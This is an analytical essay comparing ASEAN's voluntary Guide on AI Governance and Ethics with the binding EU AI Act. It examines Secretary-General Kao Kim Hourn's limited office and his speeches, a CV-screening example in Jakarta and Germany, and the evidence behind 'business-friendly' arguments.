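# Kao Kim Hourn and ASEAN's Voluntary AI Rules Compared with the EU AI Act

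## The two sets of rules and the office Kao holds

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states, founded in 1967, with its Secretariat in Jakarta. In February 2024 it published its common text on artificial intelligence, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide), which companies may choose whether to follow. The European Union's AI Act, from the same year, is a law with bans, inspections and fines. Kao Kim Hourn is the Secretary-General of ASEAN, a less powerful office than the title suggests.

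### Why ASEAN cannot pass an AI law

The January 2026 reprint of the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. The Guide still refers to ten because Timor-Leste joined only in October 2025.

The Summit, where the heads of state or government meet twice a year, is ASEAN's supreme policy-making body under the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*. Decisions rest on consultation and consensus, so a single government can normally block one. ASEAN has no parliament that can make law and no commission to propose it. The members can bind one another by treaty, as they did in November 2026 with a digital trade agreement, but Article 5 of the Charter leaves each state to pass any domestic legislation the commitment needs. A duty therefore reaches a company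 in Jakarta only through Indonesian law. Desierto, in *ASEAN's Constitutionalization of International Law*, counts this lack of direct effect among the immediate challenges for a body of ASEAN law.

Once the European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt an EU regulation, it binds companies in all 27 member states without further national laws. ASEAN could not have passed its own version of the AI Act in 2024 even if all its leaders had wanted to. The nearest equivalent would have been a treaty requiring each member to pass its own law.

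As Secretary-General, Kao can explain the Guide, defend it and encourage governments to use it, but he cannot amend it or commit ASEAN to binding rules. The ASEAN Summit appoints the Secretary-General for one five-year term, with the post rotating among member states in alphabetical order, and he serves "at the pleasure of the Heads of State or Government". He runs the Secretariat, monitors how members carry out their agreements and reports to the Summit once a year. He may present ASEAN's views to outsiders, but only "in accordance with approved policy guidelines and mandate", and neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any one government.

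Kao, a Cambodian, took office in January 2023 for a term that runs to the end of 2027. He was previously a minister attached to Cambodia's prime minister and a secretary of state at its foreign ministry, and he founded the University of Cambodia.

### The Guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. ASEAN (2024) wrote it mainly for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, in commercial and non-military settings. Shorter chapters contain recommendations for governments. Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". The Secretariat calls it "business-friendly" in The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest*.

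Seven principles come first:

- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

Under these headings, ASEAN advises deployers to disclose that they use AI, keep an audit trail, test regularly for bias, and avoid "dark patterns", which are design tricks that push users into choices they would not otherwise make.

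A four-part governance framework then sets out how companies can apply the principles. It covers internal governance structures, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management (from data collection to monitoring after launch) and communication with stakeholders. The advice on structures includes setting up a multidisciplinary ethics board, though ASEAN concedes this may be too onerous for smaller companies, which can concentrate on the risks themselves. One example is Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate where a management committee must vet all AI-related processes and decisions.

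The Guide comes closest to setting out a procedure in its method for choosing the level of human involvement. A company first decides what it wants the system to do. It then assesses how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect, and places the system on a grid of severity against probability. A system that is low on both may run by itself, as when a shopping site recommends products ("human-out-of-the-loop"). At medium risk, a person should either have full control or supervise with the power to step in, like the driver of a partly automated car ("human-over-the-loop"). At high risk, ASEAN wants tight human control. Where severity and probability are both high, the system should only advise while a person decides, as a doctor does with a predicted diagnosis ("human-in-the-loop").

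Under the grid, a system is high-risk if the severity "and/or" the probability of harm is high. That covers three of the four cells and leaves none for medium risk. More importantly, the company does the scoring. What counts as harm and how to compute it depend on context and sector, and nobody outside the company has to check the result.

The Guide has no list of prohibited uses, no penalties and no regulator. Its closest equivalent to a ban is a statement that AI systems "should not be used for malicious purposes" or to deceive users against their interests.

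In January 2025 the digital ministers added an extension for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that its recommendations are also voluntary for member states. The extension (ASEAN, 2025) covers new and heightened risks, and lists "frontier and systemic risks", those of the most capable models, for future consideration. The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which is also non-binding, sets out steps that governments can take to build their own capacity.

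### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches legal duties to each level. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical and safety uses. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image tool breaches the new ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards.

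High-risk systems are legal, but the Act places the heaviest duties on their providers. These systems are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I), or systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment before sale. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

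Fines for a prohibited practice go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Legiscope's *EU AI Act Effective Dates*, a compliance vendor's summary. The maximum is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. National authorities handle most enforcement, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and certain systems built on them. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they cooperate.

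The EU AI Act "applies globally" to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU receive a system's output.

Much of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for the Annex I products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year. The European Commission blamed late technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies it had asked to write them, missed their August 2025 deadline. Member states were also slow to set up their authorities. The table below combines the amended dates with the earlier dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the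 EU AI Act* and the date for older models in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
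| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

### Screening job applicants in Jakarta and in Germany

Suppose a company buys a tool that scores CVs and ranks them for its recruiters. The company first uses the tool in Jakarta.

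The Guide mentions CV screening as a use that can perpetuate discrimination, and lists livelihoods among the things to weigh when rating severity. A careful company would therefore rate the tool high-risk and let recruiters make every decision. It would tell applicants about the AI, check that the training data represents the people who apply, and compare results for men and women and across ethnic groups. It would also watch for "rubber stamping", where recruiters grow used to clicking "approve". All of this is advice, so a company that disagrees can rate the tool minimal-risk and let it reject people without a recruiter's involvement. The Guide provides for no complaint, inspection or fine, even if a company does nothing.

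Indonesian laws that predate the Guide still bind the company, and would do so without it. Under the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which the Guide cites, the company needs consent or another legal basis to process a CV. Applicants may object to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them, and the company must assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance. Administrative fines can reach 2% of annual revenue. The Manpower Act of 2003 separately entitles people to equal opportunity in getting a job.

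If the company uses the tool to hire in Germany, it cannot choose the risk level. The European Commission gives almost exactly this tool as an example of a high-risk system, even where recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its rankings, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The Guide treats putting a human in charge as the remedy for high risk, but the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement alone does not change the classification, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains. The high-risk duties do not apply to software that only schedules interviews or files CVs in a searchable database.

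The employer's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the tool performs
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- keep the tool's logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and inform workers' representatives and staff where the tool affects them
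- suspend use and alert the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights

Breaching these duties can cost the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*. The choices that remain voluntary are mostly technical, such as whether the supplier follows the European standards once they exist. The company's Jakarta office may also be directly subject to the Act if it uses the tool to assess candidates based in the EU, under the interpretation in Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

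But those hiring duties start on 2 December 2027, so a German employer that ignores all of them in December 2026 breaks none of the Act's high-risk rules. The prohibitions already apply, so the employer can't use a tool that reads applicants' emotions from their faces. It must also take some measures to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that the European Union softened in July. Its other obligations come from older law, namely German rules on equal treatment and works councils and the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions much as Indonesia's data protection law does. Article 2(11) of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), lets member states keep laws that protect workers better than the Act does.

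Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the European Union extends this to later copies of the same model. A private employer using an unchanged CV-ranking tool from 2026 could therefore stay outside the hiring duties indefinitely, while systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For now, the employer in Jakarta and the one in Germany are both bound mainly by data protection and employment law, so their positions are closer than a comparison of the Guide with the Act would suggest.

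## What Kao has said about the EU AI Act, and who drew the contrast

The story that ASEAN defied the European Union over AI comes from an October 2023 Reuters report, *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, published before either side had finished its text. The report described a draft of the Guide as a setback to the EU's push for globally harmonised rules. Kao does not appear in it, and he has not criticised the EU AI Act in the speeches where he has since mentioned it.

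### The Reuters report of October 2023

Reuters had seen a confidential draft sent to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. Unlike the EU's bill, the draft had no category of unacceptable risk, and it asked companies to take countries' cultural differences into account. EU officials had toured Asia earlier that year to persuade governments to follow the EU in placing new duties on technology firms, such as disclosing copyrighted material and AI-generated content.

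The criticism of the EU came from senior officials in three of what were then ten ASEAN member states. They were optimistic about AI and thought the EU was pushing for regulation before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. Reuters named neither the officials nor their countries, and the evidence for defiance is its paraphrase of what these few people thought. The one official it quoted directly was milder, describing the Guide as "guardrails" and adding, "We still want innovation." The officials did not speak for ASEAN, though they may well have reflected their governments' thinking.

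Technology executives supplied the other half of the contrast, calling the hands-off approach more business-friendly because it limits the compliance burden in a region where local laws are already complex. Reuters named only one of them, Stephen Braim of IBM, one of the companies ASEAN had consulted. He was pleased that the draft resembled the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

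The European Commission denied that it was seeking full harmonisation. "What we think is important is to have similar principles," a spokesperson told Reuters, adding that the Commission was mindful of cultural differences. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch minister for digitalisation, thought the two sides were close enough to bridge their differences.

If the Commission meant this, the draft was hardly a setback, since the Guide's principles of transparency, fairness and human oversight are also aims of the AI Act. But the Commission had an obvious reason to play down a rebuff, and its officials had also asked Asian governments for new rules on companies, which go beyond shared principles. The EU failed to get those rules into the Guide, though ASEAN could not have imposed them anyway.

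### How later coverage repeated the contrast

DW's *AI regulations* (2024) appeared six days after ASEAN released the Guide. DW credited Reuters for the story of the tour and wrote that Southeast Asia's "more business-friendly approach" could upset some in the EU. But Kan Min Yen, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told DW that he thought the region's rules were "less specific" than the EU's rather than loose. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also pointed out to DW that ASEAN members had not ruled out comprehensive laws like the AI Act.

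Wang's 2024 article for the London School of Economics, *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, slightly changes the Reuters account. The officials Reuters cited thought the EU was too quick to regulate. Wang writes that they thought it too quick to push for "global AI governance", which is a different complaint and one that Kao's speeches contradict. Wang's heading, "Defying EU AI Act", also doesn't match the article's conclusion that ASEAN is "picking no side among global powers". *Comparative Analysis of ASEAN AI Guide and EU AI Act* describes the Guide as "flexible and business-friendly" and shares two sentences about the region's digital economy with Wang's article, almost word for word. Both articles largely pass on the same account as Reuters, so they are poor corroboration for it.

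Reuters and DW both compared the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, which had become a model for other countries. According to DW, that law spread in Southeast Asia because national parliaments and governments copied much of it. If the AI Act spreads, it will probably do so in the same way. Both outlets looked for the EU's influence in ASEAN's voluntary guide, which gives little indication of whether national governments will copy the Act. Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia* already counts the EU's risk-based approach among the international benchmarks behind members' own policies.

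More recent commentary focuses less on defiance. The Star's *We can't ignore EU's AI Act* (2025) warned that voluntary codes are not enough for companies that want to do business in Europe. The European Institute for Asian Studies, a Brussels think tank, suggested in *From Connectivity to Compliance* that the EU could use its rules as "a driver for cooperation" with ASEAN.

Like Reuters, the ASEAN Secretariat calls the Guide "business-friendly". In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) described a "market-driven approach" that balances AI's economic advantages against its risks. It reported in the same passage that most member states prefer soft, voluntary regulation, and presented this as the region's own preference without contrasting it with the EU's.

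### Kao's speeches and article, 2025 to 2026

Kao (2025) did not mention the EU or its AI Act in *Keynote Speech, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*, which he gave in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Much of the speech was about ASEAN's partnership with China, including a new China-ASEAN AI Centre. He also warned that without "robust governance" AI could entrench discrimination and erode privacy, and he called for "urgent, coordinated action from the international community".

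The EU AI Act came up seventeen days later in Kuala Lumpur. Kao (2025), in *Special Address, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, listed three efforts to develop "trustworthy and responsible AI frameworks":

- the United States' AI Action Plan, "balancing innovation with safety and societal responsibility"
- China's Global AI Governance Initiative, with its "sovereignty-focused approach"
- the EU AI Act, "the world's first cross-sector legislation to regulate AI based on risk assessment"

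He said all three showed "growing international momentum toward responsible and inclusive AI governance". This grouping is generous, since the American plan is largely about removing obstacles to AI development, the Chinese initiative is a diplomatic proposal, and the AI Act is a law with fines. Kao did not say which approach he preferred. He went straight on to the Guide, saying "ASEAN too has responded with purpose", which makes the Guide part of the same movement as the AI Act. Reuters had presented the Guide as a departure from the EU's approach.

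In Kuala Lumpur, Kao complained about who gets to take part in AI governance. Citing a UN advisory body's 2024 report, he said that only seven of the UN's 193 members were engaged in major AI governance initiatives, and that 118 countries, many of them in the Global South, were "on the sidelines". (The other 68 take part in some initiatives but not all.) He asked for a framework in which every nation could help set the standards. The press paid more attention to ASEAN's own plans. Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025) led with the proposed ASEAN AI SAFE.

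Kao's November 2025 opinion article, *ASEAN's 2045 Vision, Powered by Technology Transformation*, has the phrase that sounds most like a rejection of foreign models. He wrote that the United States, China and the EU "are investing billions and setting global standards". ASEAN's approach, by contrast, "must be uniquely Southeast Asian: inclusive, collaborative, and people-centred".

None of those three adjectives concerns whether rules are voluntary. The EU also calls its approach human-centric, and the AI Act uses that word in its first article. Kao's article is more specific about what would be Southeast Asian when it discusses data. He praises open datasets in local languages, including a project covering Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Filipino, Khmer and Burmese, as part of "a distinctly Southeast Asian AI future". He also looks forward to DEFA, the digital trade treaty, because it would be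 binding. A reader could take "uniquely Southeast Asian" as a polite refusal to copy the AI Act or, equally, the American or Chinese approach.

Kao returned to Shanghai on 18 July 2026 for a meeting on global AI governance. *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026) repeats the list from Kuala Lumpur almost word for word, with the same description of the EU AI Act. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties that month, which a critic of the law could have cited, but Kao did not bring it up.

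### "Universal rules" and a voluntary baseline

In his July 2026 speech, Kao added that every country should have an equal opportunity to develop AI and benefit from it. He then warned, "The longer AI evolves without universal rules, the harder it becomes to steer". Two paragraphs later, he described the voluntary Guide as "a baseline standard to guide proper AI governance in the region".

These statements are in tension. A baseline is normally a minimum that everyone meets, but the Guide is voluntary. If AI is getting harder to steer, a company that ignores the Guide adds to that difficulty.

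The speech makes most sense if Kao wants global rules but not an ASEAN law. Just before the list, he cited the UN report's call for a global framework and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments together in Geneva that month. He concluded that no country, "large or small, can address this alone". On this reading, the Guide is what ASEAN can offer until global rules exist. The position is coherent, because an ASEAN law would reach eleven countries and most of the companies that build the strongest models are based elsewhere. But until global talks produce rules, Southeast Asia would have only voluntary guidance and whatever laws its governments pass.

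"Universal" could also refer to who writes the rules. The sentence comes right after the one about equal opportunity, and at the end of the speech Kao hoped that "a broader coalition", not only "the largest powers", would shape AI governance. That fits his complaint in Kuala Lumpur about the countries on the sidelines. It is also the closest he comes to objecting to the EU, whose rules apply to companies abroad that had no say in them. But he does not name the EU there, and the remark applies at least as well to the United States.

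Kao may also have meant something other than law by "rules". In the same speech he called DEFA "legally-binding", but he did not use that term for universal rules. If universal rules could be as voluntary as the Guide, there is no contradiction. But his warning would then lose most of its force, because voluntary global rules would do no more than voluntary regional ones to steer a developer who ignores them.

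A fourth possibility, that Kao wants the rest of the world to adopt the AI Act, has little support. He mentions the Act once, as one of three initiatives, but he proposes building on ASEAN's own work together with China's initiative.

I would not hang much on the wording in any case.

The list and the phrase "baseline standard" both come from the 2025 speech in Kuala Lumpur. Kao added the sentence about universal rules to a passage he was otherwise reusing, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

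### Audience and office

Kao's emphasis also shifts with his audience. In May 2026, two months before he warned about the lack of universal rules, he opened an AI industry centre in Beijing. In *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*, Kao (2026) said that "we must move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on deployment. He also hoped that ASEAN AI SAFE would support a governance framework reflecting "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". The two speeches conflict if taken literally, probably because he tailored the first to an industry audience and the second to a diplomatic one.

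Kao talks to European audiences about partnership. At the ASEAN-EU Business Summit in September 2025, he called the EU a pivotal partner and praised European companies for their innovation and high standards, according to Bernama's *ASEAN-EU Partnership Pivotal For Economic Integration, Resilience* (2025). Neither Bernama's report nor the Secretariat's summary, ASEAN (2025), mentions AI rules. At a farewell dinner for the EU's ambassador, Sujiro Seam, in August 2026, Kao thanked him for his "courtesy, openness, frankness" and did not bring up AI (Kao, *Remarks at the Farewell Dinner*, 2026). That silence means very little, because a farewell toast would be the wrong place to attack a law. The business summit was a more natural occasion for criticism, since many of the companies there would have to comply with the AI Act.

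No interview or speech has turned up in which Kao criticises the Act, though one may exist, because he speaks often. On the day of his Kuala Lumpur address, for example, he also gave a keynote to a roundtable of digital ministers (ASEAN, 2025). He also has more urgent business than AI. The Star's *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes* (2026) led with his fear that the ceasefire between the two member states could collapse.

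Kao's role would discourage him from making such criticism even if he agreed with it. He can speak for ASEAN only within approved policy, and the member states have not agreed on a common position against the AI Act. An unnamed official in one capital can tell a reporter that the EU moved too fast, but if Kao said it, he would be committing eleven governments to a dispute with a major trading partner. His restraint is therefore weak evidence that he approves of the Act, though the defiant statements about it came from other people.

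### What ASEAN and the EU have said together

ASEAN and EU foreign ministers met in Brunei on 27 and 28 April 2026 and issued a joint statement, *25th ASEAN-EU Ministerial Meeting (27-28 April, Brunei)* (Council of the EU, 2026). It lists AI governance, alongside secure connectivity and online scams, as one of six topics for "enhanced exchange and cooperation" under a digital work plan for 2026. Its paragraphs on digital policy contain no mention of the AI Act and no request that ASEAN adopt anything like it.

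In their statement, the ministers welcomed progress towards a set of non-binding Digital Trade Principles, through which the EU hopes to "encourage convergence around common principles" on digital trade. The Commission's spokesperson told Reuters something very similar in 2023. The statement also promises small ASEAN companies help in meeting the EU's standards and regulatory requirements. The promise covers trade in general, but it reflects a practical arrangement in which ASEAN keeps its own rules and companies that sell to Europe learn to follow European ones.

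Diplomats negotiate such statements line by line and often leave out what they can't agree on, so the absence of disagreement over AI proves little by itself. But this statement shows signs of disagreement on other subjects. It says that "most members" expressed deep concern about the war in Ukraine, and it refers to "addressing challenges" on palm oil in a non-discriminatory way. The passage on AI governance has no such qualification.

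## The case for business-friendly rules: innovation, investment and interoperability

The ASEAN Secretariat's defence of the Guide does not depend on the EU having made a mistake. It is an argument about how companies and their customers behave when rules are light. The Secretariat set it out most fully in The ASEAN Magazine in May 2024, and it has four steps:

1. Companies helped to write the Guide, so it suits companies.
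2. Its principles, such as transparency, lead users to trust AI products, and people who trust a product use it more.
3. It leaves the details to companies and local regulators, which gives businesses freedom to experiment.
4. Companies can therefore "confidently invest in AI", and its use spreads.

The article also appeals to the diversity of the member states, which is a separate argument.

In a July 2024 bulletin, ASEAN called the EU AI Act "rights-driven", American policy "market-driven" and Chinese regulation "state-driven". It also classed the Guide as "market-driven", which puts ASEAN closer to the US than to the EU. But the Secretariat also wrote that governance may "enhance legal certainty", lower regulatory risk and so bring in more investment, an argument that a defender of the AI Act could use.

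The bulletin reported on a dialogue the Secretariat held in Jakarta that June, where business speakers recommended the EU's data protection law as a reference for AI rules. They liked its principles-based approach, in which the law sets the aims and companies work out how to meet them. The law is also binding, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A binding law can leave the details to companies, so the third step of the Secretariat's argument is wrong to treat how detailed a rule is and whether anyone enforces it as the same question.

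### Trust without enforcement

Trust can grow without enforcement where users can judge a product for themselves, as they can with both of the Secretariat's examples of AI in business. Kata.ai makes customer service chatbots in Indonesian. GrabMaps makes a digital map for delivery drivers, who soon find out whether it is accurate and will stop using it if it isn't, even without a regulator.

A patient whose scan goes through diagnostic software can't judge the software in the same way, and a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the company tested its software for bias, as the Guide advises. A careless company can claim to follow the Guide as easily as one that has paid for the tests, so the claim alone gives little reason for trust. An outside audit or a valuable brand can provide some of the missing assurance.

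*Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) notes that the Act relies mainly on providers to assess their own systems, with comparatively little independent oversight. Under the Act, unlike ASEAN's voluntary rules, an authority can later demand a provider's documentation and fine it for getting the assessment wrong.

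There is little evidence on whether either kind of rule produces trust. Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, compared countries' scores on AI governance indices with their answers to a 2021 poll. In that poll, 33% of Southeast Asians expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, against 39% worldwide. Optimism rose with the strength of policy frameworks, but more clearly with practical capacity, such as skilled officials and good digital infrastructure. If capacity causes the optimism, neither a guide nor a statute will earn much trust without people to carry it out. But countries with skilled regulators also tend to be rich, so wealth may explain the optimism instead. The poll also predates both the Guide and ChatGPT.

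The Secretariat's second step also assumes that people need to trust AI before they use it. In a poll at the Jakarta dialogue, 85% of participants said they had used AI in their organisation, while 47% were more concerned than excited about generative AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32% had used AI and were more concerned than excited about generative AI. This was a business audience, not the general public, but these people adopted AI without first resolving their doubts about it.

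The July bulletin also includes an article by the Tech for Good Institute, a non-profit that received its seed funding from Grab, the company behind GrabMaps. The institute praised ASEAN's voluntary rules as a starting point, but wrote that "robust and enforceable governance frameworks are becoming increasingly vital". Light rules should suit Grab's business, which gives the institute's support for enforcement some credibility.

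### Large companies, small companies and users

Companies are useful to consult because they know which rules are unworkable and what compliance costs. But Meta, IBM and Google, which received the draft Guide, are not typical of business in Southeast Asia. About 97% of the region's businesses are micro, small or medium-sized, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A rule that Google can follow easily may still burden a company with twelve employees, even if the Guide excuses that company from having an ethics board.

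Small companies also have interests that conflict with those of large ones. Quach and Huang (2026) explain in *AI-as-a-Service*, a paper for the regional economic research body AMRO, that most ASEAN economies get the most capable AI as a service from a few foreign providers. A provider can raise its price, restrict features or retire a model, and its customers have little influence over its safeguards. A start-up in Manila that builds on a rented model therefore has less freedom to experiment than the Secretariat's argument implies.

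Binding rules could help that start-up if they applied to its supplier. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, partly to inform companies that build on them. Under a voluntary guide, the customer has to negotiate for this information. Roupakia and colleagues found that ASEAN's three regional AI texts do not directly address the imbalance of power between global technology firms and local ones. This omission would be unsurprising in a text sent to large technology firms for comment, though there is no evidence that they asked for it.

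Microsoft was the "knowledge partner" for the Jakarta dialogue. Three of its legal staff wrote an article for the bulletin on how ASEAN governments should buy AI, using Microsoft's Copilot for the first draft. They recommended flexible budgets and policies that encourage cloud computing, which Microsoft sells. The advice may be sound, but it shows how closely AI sellers were involved in the Secretariat's consultation. The bulletin's own recommendations to governments are broader and also include consulting small companies, the general public and marginalised communities.

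### Over-regulation and legal certainty

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told DW that smaller and developing countries want to avoid over-regulation because it might "constrain innovation or drive it elsewhere". This argument applies more strongly to a small market than to the EU. A developer that finds Cambodia's rules too costly can skip Cambodia, leaving Cambodians without the product, but skipping the EU means giving up a market of about 450 million people. Most ASEAN governments therefore have good reason to be careful, but it doesn't follow that the EU was wrong to legislate.

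In June 2023 some 160 executives signed a letter warning that the AI Act could jeopardise Europe's competitiveness, investment and innovation. By late 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of ASML and Siemens, had asked for a two-year "clock stop" on enforcement, according to The Star. Executives know what compliance costs them, but they have less reason to count the harm the law might prevent. The 2023 warning was also a prediction based on a draft of the law.

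The case for binding rules is that companies can plan around them. A company that follows the Guide doesn't know whether its government will pass a law in two years' time, or whether its current practices would comply. But binding law provides legal certainty only once its standards are finished and its deadlines are fixed, and the EU has so far set a poor example. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and other groups, describes "significant hurdles" in putting the Act into practice. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties, companies that had prepared for the original date did worse than competitors who had waited.

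Studies of investment and innovation have not settled the matter either. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data on AI in healthcare to compare the periods before and after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in regulatory approvals, patent filings or venture capital, except in OECD data, where averages differed between EU and non-EU countries. This is evidence against the idea that the announcement alone scared medical AI companies away. But founders might have started fewer companies, or started them elsewhere, without any effect on device approvals.

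At least one AI project is documented as having ended because of EU rules. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* describes APPRISE, a medical AI project whose large-scale trial needed almost as much documentation as final approval for sale. This burden came from the EU's medical device law, which had moved software into higher risk classes, and from the AI Act, which treats medical AI as high-risk. Flores Ceballos and colleagues argue that people who blame the Act for hindering innovation confuse research with sales, since it regulates AI systems only when they are put on the market or used. The APPRISE case suggests that research and sales are harder to separate in medicine, where a developer has to test a product on patients before selling it. The Act does require every EU country to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI before sale,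 but the deadline has been moved back a year to August 2027.

Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* cites a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. The main causes were data handling and safety checks. Since the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, much of this burden probably comes from older law, including the data protection law that business speakers praised in Jakarta.

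Investors are still funding European AI. In a European Investment Fund survey of fund managers (EIF, 2026), more than 70% invested in AI, and a similar share expected AI investment to grow over the next two to three years. Nearly 90% also thought global AI valuations were overheated, so the investment may be due more to a boom than to European rules, and nobody knows how much these managers would have invested without the Act.

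In a European Central Bank working paper on investment in 25 EU countries, Bothner (2026) treated the quality of institutions and the burden of regulation as separate influences. The Secretariat's argument would be stronger if it made the same distinction, because a company can dislike paperwork and still want reliable courts and regulators. Bothner's AI data end in 2023, before the Act became law. None of these studies can measure what the high-risk duties will cost.

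### What the GDP estimates measure

AI could raise ASEAN's GDP by 10 to 18%, or nearly US$1 trillion, by 2030, according to an estimate from the consultancy Kearney cited in the ASEAN Magazine article. ERIA's *11th ASEAN Economic Community Dialogue discusses governance to unlock AI opportunity* (2024) reports that ASEAN's Deputy Secretary-General, Nararya Soeprapto, repeated the figure at the Jakarta dialogue and then argued for business-friendly rules. Neither source gives the estimate's date.

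Kearney produced the estimate with EDBI, a Singapore investment firm. EDBI (2020) announced it in October 2020, six months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act and two years before ChatGPT. It cannot have compared the Guide with the Act, since neither existed. Of the obstacles it lists, "stifling data governance" is the closest to regulation; the others include a perceived shortage of talent and resistance inside companies. This gives the Secretariat a little support, because it suggests that bad rules on data could reduce the region's gain, but it doesn't show that rules have to be voluntary.

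The Secretariat also made a survey finding sound more positive when it copied it. It wrote that 80% of surveyed businesses were "already in the early stages of AI adoption". The Jakarta Post's *AI to add $366 billion to GDP in next decade* (2020) reported that the same 80% were "still" in the early stages and two to three years behind the United States and China. By 2024 the figure was nearly four years old.

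In his November 2025 article, Kao used a newer figure, writing that "recent research" projected a gain of US$270 billion for Southeast Asia. His footnote credits Google, which commissioned the research from the consultancy Public First. Public First's *The AI Opportunity in Southeast Asia* covers six countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Kao also praises Google's data centre investments and the training programmes that its charitable arm supports. Chadha's *Turning AI momentum in Southeast Asia into tremendous economic growth* shows that Google uses the same figure in its own work with governments. Google's interest in selling AI doesn't make the estimate wrong, but a reader who skips the footnote would not know that the research came from Google.

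Public First's *Malaysia's AI Opportunity* explains the method for one of the six countries, and the regional total probably rests on the same model:

1. Take an American database of about 800 occupations and estimate what share of the tasks in each one generative AI could automate.
2. Weight the results by American employment and wages, and match them to international job categories.
3. Add them up into a possible gain in labour productivity.
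4. Assume that the amount of capital per worker stays the same, and convert the gain into economic output.

None of these steps accounts for regulation, so the headline estimate would stay the same if Malaysia replaced its voluntary rules with a copy of the AI Act. Public First modelled how uneven adoption by age and sex would reduce the gain, and it could have modelled the effect of regulation on adoption in a similar way. Its polling found that 89% of people want responsible development, which supporters of either voluntary or binding rules could cite.

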